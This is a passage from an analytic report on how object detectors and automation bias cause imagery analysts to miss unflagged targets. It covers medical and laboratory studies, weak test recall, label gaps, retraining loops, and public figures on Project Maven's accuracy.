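| Marked the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |

Experienced readers later re-examined the cancers, and the researchers concluded that six were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six, readers with the aid were right on 33% of the unmarked cancers, and readers without it were right on 54%.

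The researchers added the unaided group only after seeing the aided group's surprising results, so they couldn't assign readers at random. But 12 of the 20 aided readers were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 unaided readers, so a lack of qualifications is unlikely to explain why the aided group did worse.

When the aid marked nothing, readers using it correctly cleared 94% of healthy cases, while readers without it cleared 88%. Readers with the aid seem to have treated an unmarked image as reassurance, which helped them clear healthy patients but also made them more likely to miss cancers.

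Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed cancers. Readers may have cut their search short because there were no marks, or they may have seen something odd and dismissed it because the aid hadn't marked it. If readers were dismissing what they saw, a more thorough search would not have helped. An imagery analyst could likewise dismiss a vague shape under netting because the detector hadn't flagged it.

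The readers were told to examine the films as usual before looking at the aid's marks. The difference still appeared, perhaps because they recorded their decisions only after seeing the marks.

Not many of the readers noticed how badly the aid was doing, either. Ten returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought the aid had missed the same proportion of cancers as in an earlier trial, although it had missed about 30% then and 67% this time. Five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

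That earlier trial, with 50 readers and 180 cases, found no significant effect of the aid on average. But a later analysis found that the aid helped or harmed depending on the reader's ability and the difficulty of the case, according to AuntMinnieEurope. A military unit that tested only whether a display changed its analysts' average performance could likewise overlook that they had become worse at finding unflagged objects.

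### Cues in military and laboratory scenes

In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, Yeh and Wickens (2000) asked 16 military personnel to find camouflaged targets in simulated terrain while also matching features of the terrain. They tested how cues pointing to targets, and the reliability of those cues, affected attention and trust.

In related experiments from the same group, cues helped people find the cued targets but drew attention away from others. In one experiment, a nuclear device sometimes appeared in the scene without warning, and participants were told to report it before any other target. They were still better at finding the targets they expected, and cueing made them more likely to miss the device. They found unexpected targets more often when the display fixed its symbols to the terrain rather than to the screen.

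The device was both unexpected and uncued, so the result is most relevant to an analyst who is checking flags on tanks and doesn't expect a new type of launcher. It is less relevant to a second, unflagged tank, because the analyst already has tanks in mind. *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (2024), a doctoral thesis, also found that relevant cues impaired the search for uncued targets, and a repeat of the experiment in virtual reality gave the same result.

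In 2012, Trafton Drew and colleagues used eye tracking to study the same problem in people with no medical training. Participants searched for a target hidden in visual noise, some with a simulated aid that marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. The aid improved performance overall, but participants who used it missed more of the unmarked targets than those who searched without it. In a second experiment, the aid indicated what an object was rather than where to look. Participants who used this aid did not miss significantly more unmarked targets, but they did not perform better overall either. In both experiments, people with the aid looked at less of the picture.

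### When objects are rare

People miss a larger share of objects when those objects are rare, even without a detector's help. In experiments that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, participants searched simulated luggage for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in a hundred did.

A detector makes objects rarer in the imagery it leaves unflagged. Wolfe, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), describes the opposite effect in medical screening. If software removes half of the cases but none of the cancers, prevalence among the cases that radiologists read rises from 0.4% to 0.8%. Unflagged imagery corresponds to the cases that the software removes. On the invented strip, prevalence is 5% overall but only about 1% in the squares left unflagged at a threshold of 0.5, and 0.6% at a threshold of 0.2. As the detector improves, analysts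 will find objects in the rest of the frame less often and will find it harder to keep looking carefully.

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) studied rare targets and computer aids together in a simulated mammogram search. Participants were more likely to misidentify a mass if it fell outside the aid's mark. But with the aid, rarity had no such effect when participants searched for a range of targets. If this carries over, it might help analysts who look for several classes of vehicle at once.

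### Aids that find more in total

Some experiments have found that aids improve detection overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammography examinations, half of them with cancer, with and without AI. With AI, the probability that a reader rated a random cancer as more suspicious than a random healthy case, a standard measure of accuracy, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, although that difference could be due to chance.

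The radiologists also looked at less of each image when they used AI, with fixations covering 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. They spent longer looking at the cancer itself, 5.4 seconds compared with 4.4 without AI. The researchers call this a more efficient search, which is true if the AI's marks are in the right places. The averages don't contradict Taib's result, because they combine cancers that the AI marked with any that it missed.

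Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes another favourable study, published a week after Taib's, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection rate closer to that of breast specialists.

An aid can improve the total and still make people worse at finding what it misses. Let r be the detector's recall, g the increase in the share of flagged objects that analysts find, and l the decrease in the share of unflagged objects that they find. The aid increases the total number found only if

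r × g > (1 − r) × l

Suppose that l is 32 percentage points, as in Taib's experiment. If the detector's recall is 90%, the aid increases the total number of objects found as long as analysts find at least 3.6 points more of the flagged objects. The gain has to exceed 32 points if recall is 50%, and 96 points if recall is 25%. At 25%, the aid could help only if analysts had been finding almost none of the flagged objects without it. A unit that has only a review log doesn't know its detector's recall, so it can't tell whether its display helps analysts find more objects or fewer, though it might still prefer the display for the hours it saves.

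Readers don't always defer to software. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined cases in which a human gave a second opinion after an AI or another human. The second reader's odds of correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when the AI had given it. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI went first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms. Unlike an analyst looking at unflagged ground, these readers had an explicit opinion to confirm or overturn in every case.

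The most encouraging results from real drone imagery come from mine clearance in Ukraine. Norwegian People's Aid's *AI and Non-Technical Survey* compares teams that analysed images with and without AI over six weeks. The team with AI identified more than twice as much confirmed hazardous area per hour of work. Over a year, the charity used AI-assisted drone imagery in surveys at 13.4% of its sites in the country, and these surveys accounted for 76.4% of the hazardous area it identified there. The charity doesn't claim that AI caused these differences, and some sites may have been more heavily mined than others. The study also didn't measure what share of the visible evidence the AI or the analysts missed.

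### Searching first, or replacing the boxes

Analysts might keep searching for themselves if they reviewed the image before seeing the detector's output. Chorev, Shoshan and colleagues (2020), in *The Case of Missed Cancers*, tested AI as a "safety net" for radiologists. The radiologist reads the images and records a decision. The AI analyses the same case separately and raises an alert only if it finds a likely cancer in a patient the radiologist has cleared.

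The researchers simulated this on 2,638 past examinations and weighted the results to match ordinary screening. For every 1,000 examinations, radiologists using mammograms alone missed about 5.9 cancers. The AI would have raised 10.7 alerts, 0.6 of them correct. It would therefore have recovered 10.7% of the missed cancers (uncertainty range 0% to 23%), with 16 false alerts for each cancer recovered. The researchers counted every correct alert as a cancer found, so the benefit would be smaller if radiologists dismissed some correct alerts.

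Many of the missed cancers were probably impossible to see. An expert who reviewed the 90 in the sample could find only 35 on the original mammograms, and the AI had identified eight of those, or 23%. In a separate test with five radiologists and 120 examinations, three of the radiologists missed a total of four cancers that the AI would have caught, and the AI would have added no false alarms.

In the equivalent procedure for imagery, an analyst would search the frame, save a list of objects, and only then see the detector's flags. The detector could not influence that first search, which would serve as a reference search. But this order would not save the analyst any search time.

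Software could make analysts look at the image first by hiding the flags until they had saved a list of the objects they found. That would be stricter than Alberdi's study, which instructed readers to look first. Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before opening the AI's output. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Gommers's team is studying whether AI information should appear as soon as a reader opens a case or only on request.

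Another option is to replace the boxes with graded highlighting, which makes parts of an image more or less prominent according to the detector's confidence. Boxes hide most of the information in the detector's scores. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a place that scored 0.49 looks the same as one that scored 0.01. Ronald Kneusel and Michael Mozer proposed graded highlighting in 2017, and in their experiments with artificial and natural images, people performed better with it than with boxes.

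Graded highlighting can help only with objects that the detector gave some score. On the invented strip, the detector missed ten tanks at a threshold of 0.5. Five of them scored above 0.2 and would have received a faint highlight. The other five would have looked much like bare ground, and could become even harder to see if the software dims low-scoring areas.

Warnings may help too. In experiments with simulated mammogram search, strong warnings about the aid's failings reduced over-reliance on it, while a milder message had no effect. *AegisBench* recommends telling search-and-rescue operators the specific conditions in which a detector finds almost nobody. A unit can give such a warning only if someone has measured how often the detector misses people in those conditions.

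### From radiologists and students to imagery analysts

Readers in the medical experiments had to find every cancer in the image, whether or not the software had marked it, and they still overlooked unmarked cancers. An analyst who only accepts or rejects flags has less reason to look elsewhere, so the medical results may understate how often such analysts miss unflagged objects.

People can miss even a large object when they are looking for something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules without computer aid. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it. An analyst checking flags on trucks could overlook an aircraft for the same reason.

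In other respects, the medical results may be too pessimistic. Detectors sometimes miss objects that are obvious to a person, and a tank on open sand is much easier to see than a faint tumour. The cancers in Alberdi's study were unusually hard to detect, and even unaided readers missed about half of the unmarked ones. But a mammography case in that study had four images, while a satellite strip can have a thousand squares, most of which will not be on the screen large enough for a tank to be recognisable.

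The experiments also contained far more objects, and more software errors, than real work would. Two-thirds of Taib's cases were cancers, and the software had missed 35% of those cancers. More frequent errors should give people more reason to be careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. So a good detector might leave fewer tanks unflagged but make analysts more likely to overlook each one it misses.

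Experience offers some protection against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. All the radiologists received suggestions, so the experiment doesn't measure how well experts search without them.

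The most relevant military evidence also comes from a task that didn't require anyone to search for objects the algorithm had left out. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, which is a reason for some optimism about how officers will treat wrong flags.

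None of these experiments counted the unflagged objects that working military analysts found in satellite images or drone video with and without a detector's boxes. Without such a test, a unit can't use the number of missed objects its analysts notice to estimate the total. Suppose its analysts add ten unflagged tanks to the log by hand. If they notice 71% of the tanks that the detector misses, as Taib's unaided readers did with cancers, the detector missed about 14. If they notice 39%, it missed about 26, and if they notice 21%, as Alberdi's aided readers did, it missed about 48.

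## Why recall measured before fielding may not hold in the field

Developers can measure a detector's recall before fielding it by running it on test images in which people have marked every tank and truck. Unlike a review log, this test shows which objects the detector missed. A programme office could therefore cite the result, say 90% recall, as evidence that it already knows how much its detector misses.

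To use that 90% as an estimate of recall in the field, the office has to assume that:

1. the test images resemble the imagery that the detector processes in the field;
2. the detector's classes cover every kind of object that analysts want to find;
3. the labels on the test images are complete.

The threshold must also be the one used in the test.

### Which objects detectors miss

Recall is an average over easy and hard objects, so it changes when the mix changes. Take an invented detector that finds 95% of tanks in the open, 60% of tanks partly in shadow or under trees, and 10% of tanks that their crews have hidden well. If these make up 85%, 10% and 5% of the tanks in the test images, the test gives

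0.85 × 95% + 0.10 × 60% + 0.05 × 10% = 87%

If the shares in the field are 40%, 30% and 30%, recall there is

0.40 × 95% + 0.30 × 60% + 0.30 × 10% = 59%

The detector finds each kind of tank as well as it did in the test, but its overall recall is 28 points lower in the field.

Small objects are hard to detect because they cover so few pixels. The tank in the earlier example covers 14 by 7 pixels at half a metre per pixel. Many detectors predict their smallest boxes on a grid whose cells are eight pixels by eight, so the tank is less than two cells long and about one cell wide. A shadow or a branch across the tank further reduces the detail the detector can use.

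Low contrast has a similar effect. *SDM-Car* (2024) tested detectors on satellite video of vehicles that barely stand out from the ground. Detectors trained on an older collection of videos did worse on these vehicles than on the older test videos. Training them on examples with many dim vehicles raised their recall by 17.5 points on average.

Other misses arise from gaps in the training images. A detector trained on images taken from directly overhead may fail on a slanted view, which shows a vehicle's side. A detector may also miss rare equipment because it had few examples to learn from, or miss a vehicle that its crew has altered. It may have learned the background along with the object. If most of the tanks in the training images stood on sand, the detector may do worse on tanks in snow or long grass.

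Adversaries deliberately add to these difficulties. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at NGA, warns that models trained on a fixed set of images can quickly become obsolete as adversaries modify equipment and use deception. Pierson adds that classification rules routinely keep developers from the imagery they need to retrain them.

An opponent has most reason to hide the equipment that matters most, so the objects a detector misses are unlikely to be a random sample. A detector that finds 88 of 90 trucks and 2 of 10 missile launchers has a recall of 90%, but misses eight of the ten objects a commander most wants to know about. Reporting recall for each class would reveal this if the test images contained enough launchers, hidden as they would be in the field.

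The second assumption fails when analysts want to find a class that the detector wasn't trained on. The detector may label such an object as the most similar class it was trained on, or not flag it at all. The laboratory test can't reveal this problem if its labels cover only the trained classes. Suppose there are 100 tanks and 50 launchers in the field, and a detector with no launcher class finds 90 tanks and no launchers. Its recall for the objects analysts want is 60%, although the laboratory may correctly report 90% for tanks.

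High recall for a broad class such as "tank" doesn't show how many T-90s the detector would find and name correctly. Pierson notes that analysts often need to know only that an object is a tank, while targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90.

### New regions, sensors and weather

Researchers have tested the first assumption most. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on detectors and lists changes in weather, operating environment and object appearance among the causes of worse performance. Many studies report only mean average precision (mAP), which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and averages the result over the classes. It is useful for ranking detectors but doesn't give the share of objects missed at the threshold a unit uses.

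*SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) also reports recall. The team trained 35 detectors on images taken from a ground robot in Italy, which showed inert copies of two types of landmine lying on the ground. They then tested the detectors on new Italian images and on images from the United States. They set each detector's threshold on Italian images, much as a programme would before fielding.

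The detectors' recall ranged from 70% to 85% in Italy and from 18% to 68% in the United States, where 31 of the 35 detectors found fewer than half of the mines. The table shows five of the detectors.

| Detector | mAP, Italy | mAP, US | Recall, Italy | Recall, US | Precision, Italy | Precision, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 Medium | 0.888 | 0.486 | 83.0% | 31.6% | 90.9% | 70.6% |
| YOLOv8 XLarge | 0.885 | 0.480 | 82.7% | 41.6% | 90.3% | 44.1% |
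| YOLOv12 Small | 0.908 | 0.470 | 84.7% | 39.7% | 91.8% | 45.9% |
| D-FINE XLarge | 0.779 | 0.449 | 76.4% | 36.1% | 91.1% | 97.8% |
| RF-DETR Large | 0.880 | 0.799 | 80.5% | 67.5% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

The two YOLOv8 models have almost the same mAP in the United States, but one finds 32% of the mines and the other 42%. YOLOv12 Small had the highest mAP and recall of all 35 detectors in Italy, so a programme relying on the Italian results might well have chosen it, although RF-DETR Large would have found far more of the mines in the United States.

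D-FINE XLarge would be the most misleading detector in accept-or-reject review. For every 1,000 mines in view in Italy, analysts would accept 764 flags and reject about 75. In the United States, they would accept 361 and reject about eight. They would see that almost every flag was correct, but not that the detector now missed nearly two-thirds of the mines. Its precision probably rose partly because mines appeared in 81% of the American images and only 27% of the Italian test images. With the other four detectors, analysts would see precision fall, most sharply with YOLOv8 XLarge and YOLOv12 Small.

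These are close-up pictures of small mines, so the percentages don't apply to tanks in satellite images. The American images also differed from the Italian ones in slope, vegetation, viewpoint and the appearance of the mines, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

Even a test on familiar terrain can overstate a detector's performance if the test images are too similar to the training images. Lekhak and colleagues cite earlier work on drone images of one of the same mines, in which accuracy was 99.3% on test images only partly separate from the training set and 71.5% on images wholly separate from it. A programme that cut one satellite image into tiles and split the tiles between the training and test sets would risk overstating performance in the same way.

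Region also affects vehicle detection. The German Aerospace Center's *XWHEEL dataset for vehicle detection in the Global South from aerial imagery* notes that most existing datasets come from the global North. Detectors built on them are of limited use elsewhere, partly because the number and types of vehicles differ. Maven's detectors reportedly also did worse in new terrain and snow.

A detector's performance can vary with the kind of scene, even within a single region. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, a project by Carnegie Mellon University and the Army Research Laboratory, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) generated 5,453 artificial aerial images with known scenes, seasons and weather to look for weaknesses in vehicle detectors trained on three real datasets. Urban and industrial scenes were repeatedly among those where the detectors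 performed worst, and tests on real images showed a similar pattern. Adding a couple of thousand real images of a kind of scene the detectors handled poorly to the training set raised average precision by up to 13%. Average precision, the team's main measure, doesn't show how many more vehicles the detectors found.

Changing the sensor has less predictable effects. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) took a model fine-tuned on images from the Sentinel-2 satellites and tested it on images from another satellite, Kanyini. The model did substantially worse at detecting clouds but slightly better at mapping floods. Neither task involves finding vehicles, but the result is a reason to retest each task on each new sensor.

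Bad weather and darkness can reduce recall to almost nothing. *AegisBench* simulated nine conditions at three levels of severity on two sets of drone images containing people, collected in clear daylight. It kept each detector's threshold fixed. On one set, rain reduced the three detectors' recall by at most 11% of its original value. In the worst low-light setting, which kept 4.5% of the light and corresponded to a dim dusk, all three detectors had a recall of zero on both sets. They did no better when scored without a fixed threshold. In real night images, only 2 of 759 people were found.

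In the audit, training the detectors on images with milder darkness raised recall in the worst simulated setting by 6 to 19 percentage points but didn't help with the real night images.

The literature discussed in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) suggests that fog also acts mainly by increasing misses. In *RT-SDGOD* (2026), a detector from the RF-DETR family, which did best on the American mines, failed in unfamiliar scenes mainly by missing distant, small and weather-obscured objects. So a detector that copes well with one change may still do badly with another.

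### When the test labels are incomplete

The third assumption is that labellers marked every object in the test images. If they overlook a tank and the detector misses it too, the test doesn't count it as a miss. Suppose the images contain 1,000 tanks, of which labellers marked 800. The detector finds 760 of the marked tanks and 40 of the 200 unmarked ones. Measured recall is 760 out of 800, or 95%, but true recall is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The test also counts the 40 unmarked tanks that the detector found as false alarms.

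Lekhak and colleagues found many such errors when they checked the original labels of their mine images frame by frame. Of the 17,522 Italian training images labelled as empty, at least 1,038 contained a visible mine. They relabelled the whole collection by hand and had three reviewers vote on every correction, but they don't regard the new labels as free of errors.

The team scored the same detections from five YOLOv8 models against both the old and new labels for the Italian test images. The average mAP was 43.0% against the old labels and 87.5% against the new ones. The old labels made the detectors look worse than they were because many boxes were missing, loosely drawn or in the wrong place. Labels can also make a detector look better than it is when they leave out the same objects that it misses.

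This is a particular danger when software proposes the labels and people only confirm them. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) describes a large photograph collection in which a classifier suggested what each picture contained and people verified its suggestions. Two experts then looked for what the process had left out. The verified labels had a recall of 43%, or 59% excluding objects that the experts considered difficult. With 600 classes, the task was much harder than labelling tanks and trucks. But once people had verified that a class was present in a picture, the collection's boxes covered 98.2% of the objects in that class, so most of the gap came from classes the classifier had failed to suggest.

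Panev and colleagues labelled their artificial images in a similar way to save time. Several AI models proposed boxes around vehicles, and people accepted or rejected them. Pooling the proposals should have left fewer vehicles unlabelled, but a vehicle that none of the models proposed would have no label, so it would not be counted as a miss if a detector failed to flag it.

Accrediting the test procedure would not remove this problem unless the accreditor also checked how people had found the objects they labelled.

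### How retraining on accepted flags can hide misses

Incomplete labels do more damage when developers also train on them. Analysts' decisions are a tempting source of training data, since they are plentiful and come from the imagery the unit actually uses. If a programme retrains on nothing else, the process runs as follows:

1. The detector flags some of the tanks in the new imagery and misses others.
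2. Analysts judge the flags. Each accepted flag becomes a positive example, a box labelled "tank", and each rejected flag becomes an example of background.
3. Developers cut training tiles from the imagery. A missed tank in one of these tiles has no box.
4. The training software compares regions of each tile with the labelled boxes. A region that overlaps a box sufficiently counts as a tank, and the rest count as background, including the region around the missed tank.
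5. Whenever the model gives that region a high score, the software treats the score as an error and adjusts the model to lower it.
6. The new detector gives lower scores to similar tanks, so analysts see fewer of them and the next log contains fewer still.

Yang, Liang and Carin (2020) point out in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* that standard training implicitly assumes that unlabelled regions are background. A missed tank therefore becomes a wrong example of background, whether it is in a tile around an accepted flag or in a tile without flags that developers include as an example of empty ground.

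A test set made from the same log will hide the damage. Suppose developers set aside imagery containing 1,000 tanks. The old detector flagged 800 of them, and analysts accepted all 800, so those became the test labels. The retrained detector finds 770 of the 800, plus 10 of the 200 that the old one missed. The programme would report a recall of 96% (770 of 800), although true recall had fallen from 80% to 78%. If the programme had also kept its original hand-labelled test set, it might notice the fall, at least for the kinds of tank in that set.

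The clearest measurements of this effect come from medicine. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupled Gradient Harmonized Detector for Partial Annotation*, randomly deleted between 20% and 70% of the training labels from microscope images, then trained a detector to find a type of cancer cell. They tested it on fully labeled images. They also measured its recall on the training images, separately for cells with kept labels and cells with deleted labels.

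| | 20% of labels deleted | 70% of labels deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training: recall on test images | 55% | 19% |
| Standard training: recall on cells with deleted labels | 36% | 10% |
| Standard training: recall on cells with kept labels | 91% | 91% |
| Modified training: recall on test images | 87% | 69% |

With standard training, recall on the test images fell by almost two-thirds, but recall on the labelled training cells stayed at 91%. A developer who had only the kept labels would have seen no change. That 91% partly reflects how well the detector memorised its training examples, so a separate test set with the same gaps might have given a lower figure. The results also come from one split of the images, whose original labels were incomplete.

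The experiment deleted labels at random, so the unlabelled cells looked like the labelled ones and the detector learned from contradictory examples of the same kind of object. In a retraining loop, the unlabelled tanks are mostly the ones that the old detector had trouble detecting. The new detector might therefore remain good at finding tanks in the open while learning more consistently to treat partly hidden tanks as background. Overall recall could fall less than in the experiment, but recall for partly hidden tanks could fall further.

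Lekhak and colleagues measured the combined effect of missing, false and badly drawn labels in the mine images. They trained one group of YOLOv8 models on the old labels and another on the new ones, and scored both against the new labels. The new training labels raised average mAP from 60.4% to 87.5% on the Italian test images but only from 38.4% to 42.9% on the American ones. Complete labels for images from one region did not make up for a lack of training images from the other.

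Several training methods reduce the damage from missing labels:

- Soft sampling gives background regions different weights in training according to how far they overlap labelled objects. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) also found that missing labels barely affected the first stage of a two-stage detector, which proposes regions that may contain an object. The damage arises mainly in the second stage, which classifies them.
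- Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss*, adjust the training signal from possible unlabelled objects in faster, one-stage detectors, which are more vulnerable to the problem.
- Yang and colleagues train the detector to treat unlabelled regions as unknown, so that they may contain objects.
- Lin and colleagues reduce the influence of a region that has no label but gets a high score, because it may well be an unlabelled cell. They do this only in images of diseased tissue. In images of healthy tissue, which contain no such cells, they treat a high score as a real error and increase its influence.

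In Lin's experiment, this last method kept recall at 69% even with 70% of the labels deleted. Its measured precision was 42%, compared with 61% for standard training, though some of the apparent false alarms were probably real cells without labels.

The method depends on having images that are known to contain no cells. The equivalent for tanks would be tiles that somebody had searched and found empty, which accept-or-reject review doesn't provide. The method also relies on the model giving an unlabelled object a high score at some point during training. If a hidden tank never gets a high score, reducing the penalty for high scores won't help the model detect it, and a person would have to find and label it.

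### What monitoring can detect

A programme can watch for signs that field conditions no longer resemble test conditions. Software can compare new images with the training images by brightness, contrast, blur, location and season, and by the numerical features that a neural network extracts from them. Lekhak's team compared such features for 3,000 Italian and 3,000 American images and found that the two sets fell into largely separate groups. A programme that ran a similar check before using the detector in the United States would have had good reason to doubt that its Italian results would hold there.

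Software can also track the number of flags per square kilometre, the distribution of the detector's scores and the share of flags that analysts reject. A sudden fall in scores after the first snow would be a useful warning. But a fall in the number of flags, like a fall in the number of confirmed tanks, is ambiguous, because some of the tanks may have left.

Measurements of the images, such as contrast, don't show how many objects a detector will miss. In *AegisBench*, the most severe smoke and dust reduced image contrast to almost the same level, so a monitor that tracked contrast would have given nearly the same reading for both. But on one of the two datasets, a YOLOv11 detector found 39% of people in the smoke and 6% in the dust.

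Some changes affect too few pixels for a monitor of whole-image statistics to detect. A hundred of the tanks in the earlier example cover fewer than 10,000 of the strip's billion pixels. If their crews hid them better, the detector might miss all hundred while the image statistics hardly changed.

Adding up the scores of every box below the threshold would estimate how many tanks were missed in those boxes if the scores were well calibrated, so that 3% of the boxes that scored 0.03 contained tanks, for example. With 2,000 boxes averaging 0.03, the estimate would be 60 tanks. But calibration can change with the imagery, and analysts' decisions can check it only above the threshold. The estimate would also leave out every tank without a box.

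Pierson recommends building retraining and performance monitoring into a computer-vision system's approval from the start. The paper also recommends making machine detection the default and requiring a justification for manual scanning. A programme that followed both recommendations would have to accept measuring recall as a justification, because its monitors would otherwise have nothing to compare the unflagged imagery with.

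Monitoring can still prevent some mistakes without counting misses. For example, a simple light-level check could mark a frame as too dark for the detector to search, so an analyst wouldn't take the lack of boxes as evidence that nobody was there.

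## What public sources report about misses in US military and intelligence use

No public source appears to give the recall of any detector that American analysts use. Journalists have published several percentages for Project Maven and one for an Air Force experiment, but they mostly call these "accuracy" or "success" without saying what the testers counted. Most of the figures are years old, and developers have retrained many of the detectors since.

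An official could honestly quote very different percentages from one test as a detector's accuracy. Suppose 100 tanks are visible in a set of images. A detector flags 50 of them, labels 30 "tank" and 20 "truck", and raises no other flags. It correctly names 60% of the tanks it flags. Its precision for tanks is 100%, because everything it labels "tank" is a tank, and its recall for tanks is 30%, because it labels 30 of the 100 tanks "tank".

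### The first trials

Maven's first fielded product recognised objects in video from the ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. The team deployed the software to the Middle East in December 2017, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The earliest accuracy figures come from a news report that month, Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), which Kummer (2017) reposted. The software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time a few days into the trial, and about 80% of the time just over a week in, after several updates.

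The report quotes Lieutenant General Shanahan, Maven's director, and the percentages presumably came from the project itself, but it is unclear what they measure. International Business Times UK describes analysts correcting the software when it mischaracterised an object, which helped it learn. Analysts can make such corrections only where the software has marked something, so the 80% may be the share of marks with the right label. If so, people the software did not mark would not have affected the figure.

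The 80% figure also came after the software had been adjusted to one location six times in about eight days. Shanahan explained that a real location might have more scrub, fewer buildings or different animals than the training video, so the first five days of a deployment were important for tuning. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how the software would have performed on its first day at another location.

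Users' accounts were less favourable. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, recounts that Maven's team also sent algorithms to Somalia before the end of 2017, where special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book, reports that algorithms in Somalia labelled clouds as flying school buses. In Afghanistan the next year, the software labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings.

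The operators in Somalia later found that detections of people and vehicles could sometimes help them, although more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. This is one of the few published figures with a clear meaning. It puts precision below 50%, but recall could still have been high or low. Kraus doesn't say who did the count or how much video it covered.

Nearly two years after the Pentagon began taking AI to the battlefield, General Mike Holmes, the head of Air Combat Command, said the algorithms were not yet as reliable as teams of people. *The US Military's AI Can't Find Targets On Its Own* (Weisgerber) reports that Holmes thought the algorithms were getting better at identifying people and cars in drone video.

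### The Air Force test described in 2021

The Air Force figure comes from an experiment separate from Maven. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described it to the news site Defense One in 2021. Defense One's report, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, says that an experimental target recognition program did well under perfect conditions. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said it was "accurate maybe about 25 percent" of the time. The flyingpenguin blog post *Subtle Tweak to AI Blows Up Missile Accuracy Test* reproduces the passage containing this quote.

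According to Air Force Times, the 90% was the program's own confidence, which matches the wording of Defense One's headline. The two numbers therefore show that the program's scores were badly calibrated for the new data, not that its measured accuracy fell from 90% to 25%. A unit that read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of a missile would have been wrong most of the time.

The 25% could be recall, meaning the program found one missile in four, or precision, meaning one flag in four marked a missile. Simpson's remark that the program was "confidently wrong" fits false alarms and wrong labels better than misses, because a detector gives a missed missile a low score or no box. But if the program classified whole images instead of drawing boxes, it could also have given a high confidence score to "no missile" for an image that contained one.

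The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result can't show which change did the damage.

### Sixty per cent against 84

In 2024, Bloomberg reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Bloomberg's Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that she wrote a magazine article after the 18th Airborne Corps gave her an unclassified demonstration of the Maven Smart System. The figures may come from there.

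Later summaries describe the test differently. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Maven and analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps identified "objects". An article on Nordot says the task was to identify a tank using various types of imaging data, and that Maven's figure fell to 30% in snow.

If the testers showed each participant a picture of a vehicle and asked what it was, these figures measure classification, not how many tanks Maven failed to notice. If the task was to search a larger scene, the figures are closer to recall, and Maven would have missed 40% of the tanks, or 70% in snow, while the analysts would have missed 16%. It is unclear from either summary how many tanks there were or whether Maven and the analysts worked on the same images.

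Even if the figures measure recall, they don't show that analysts working alone would find more objects. On the invented strip with 50 tanks, a detector with 60% recall would find 30. Analysts with 84% recall would find about four if they had time to search only a tenth of the strip. Maven's developers made a similar point to Manson, who told The Wire China that they considered the comparison unfair because algorithms could scan areas no human could cover.

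They also struggled to test accuracy because they had no human baseline. The 84% figure is at least an attempt at one, but a commander who wants to know how many tanks remain unflagged needs a measure of the detector's accuracy on the imagery in question.

### Afghanistan, the Philippines and Ukraine

Manson's book gives the most detailed public account of how Maven's detectors performed in new places. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models whose "success rates" had been 70% in Afghanistan managed only 30% in the Philippines, where the people in view had dense jungle behind them rather than dry, dusty ground. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was 30% or lower and that the objects were different too. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of reporting that cites the book, says the first generation of models had detection accuracy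 below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions.

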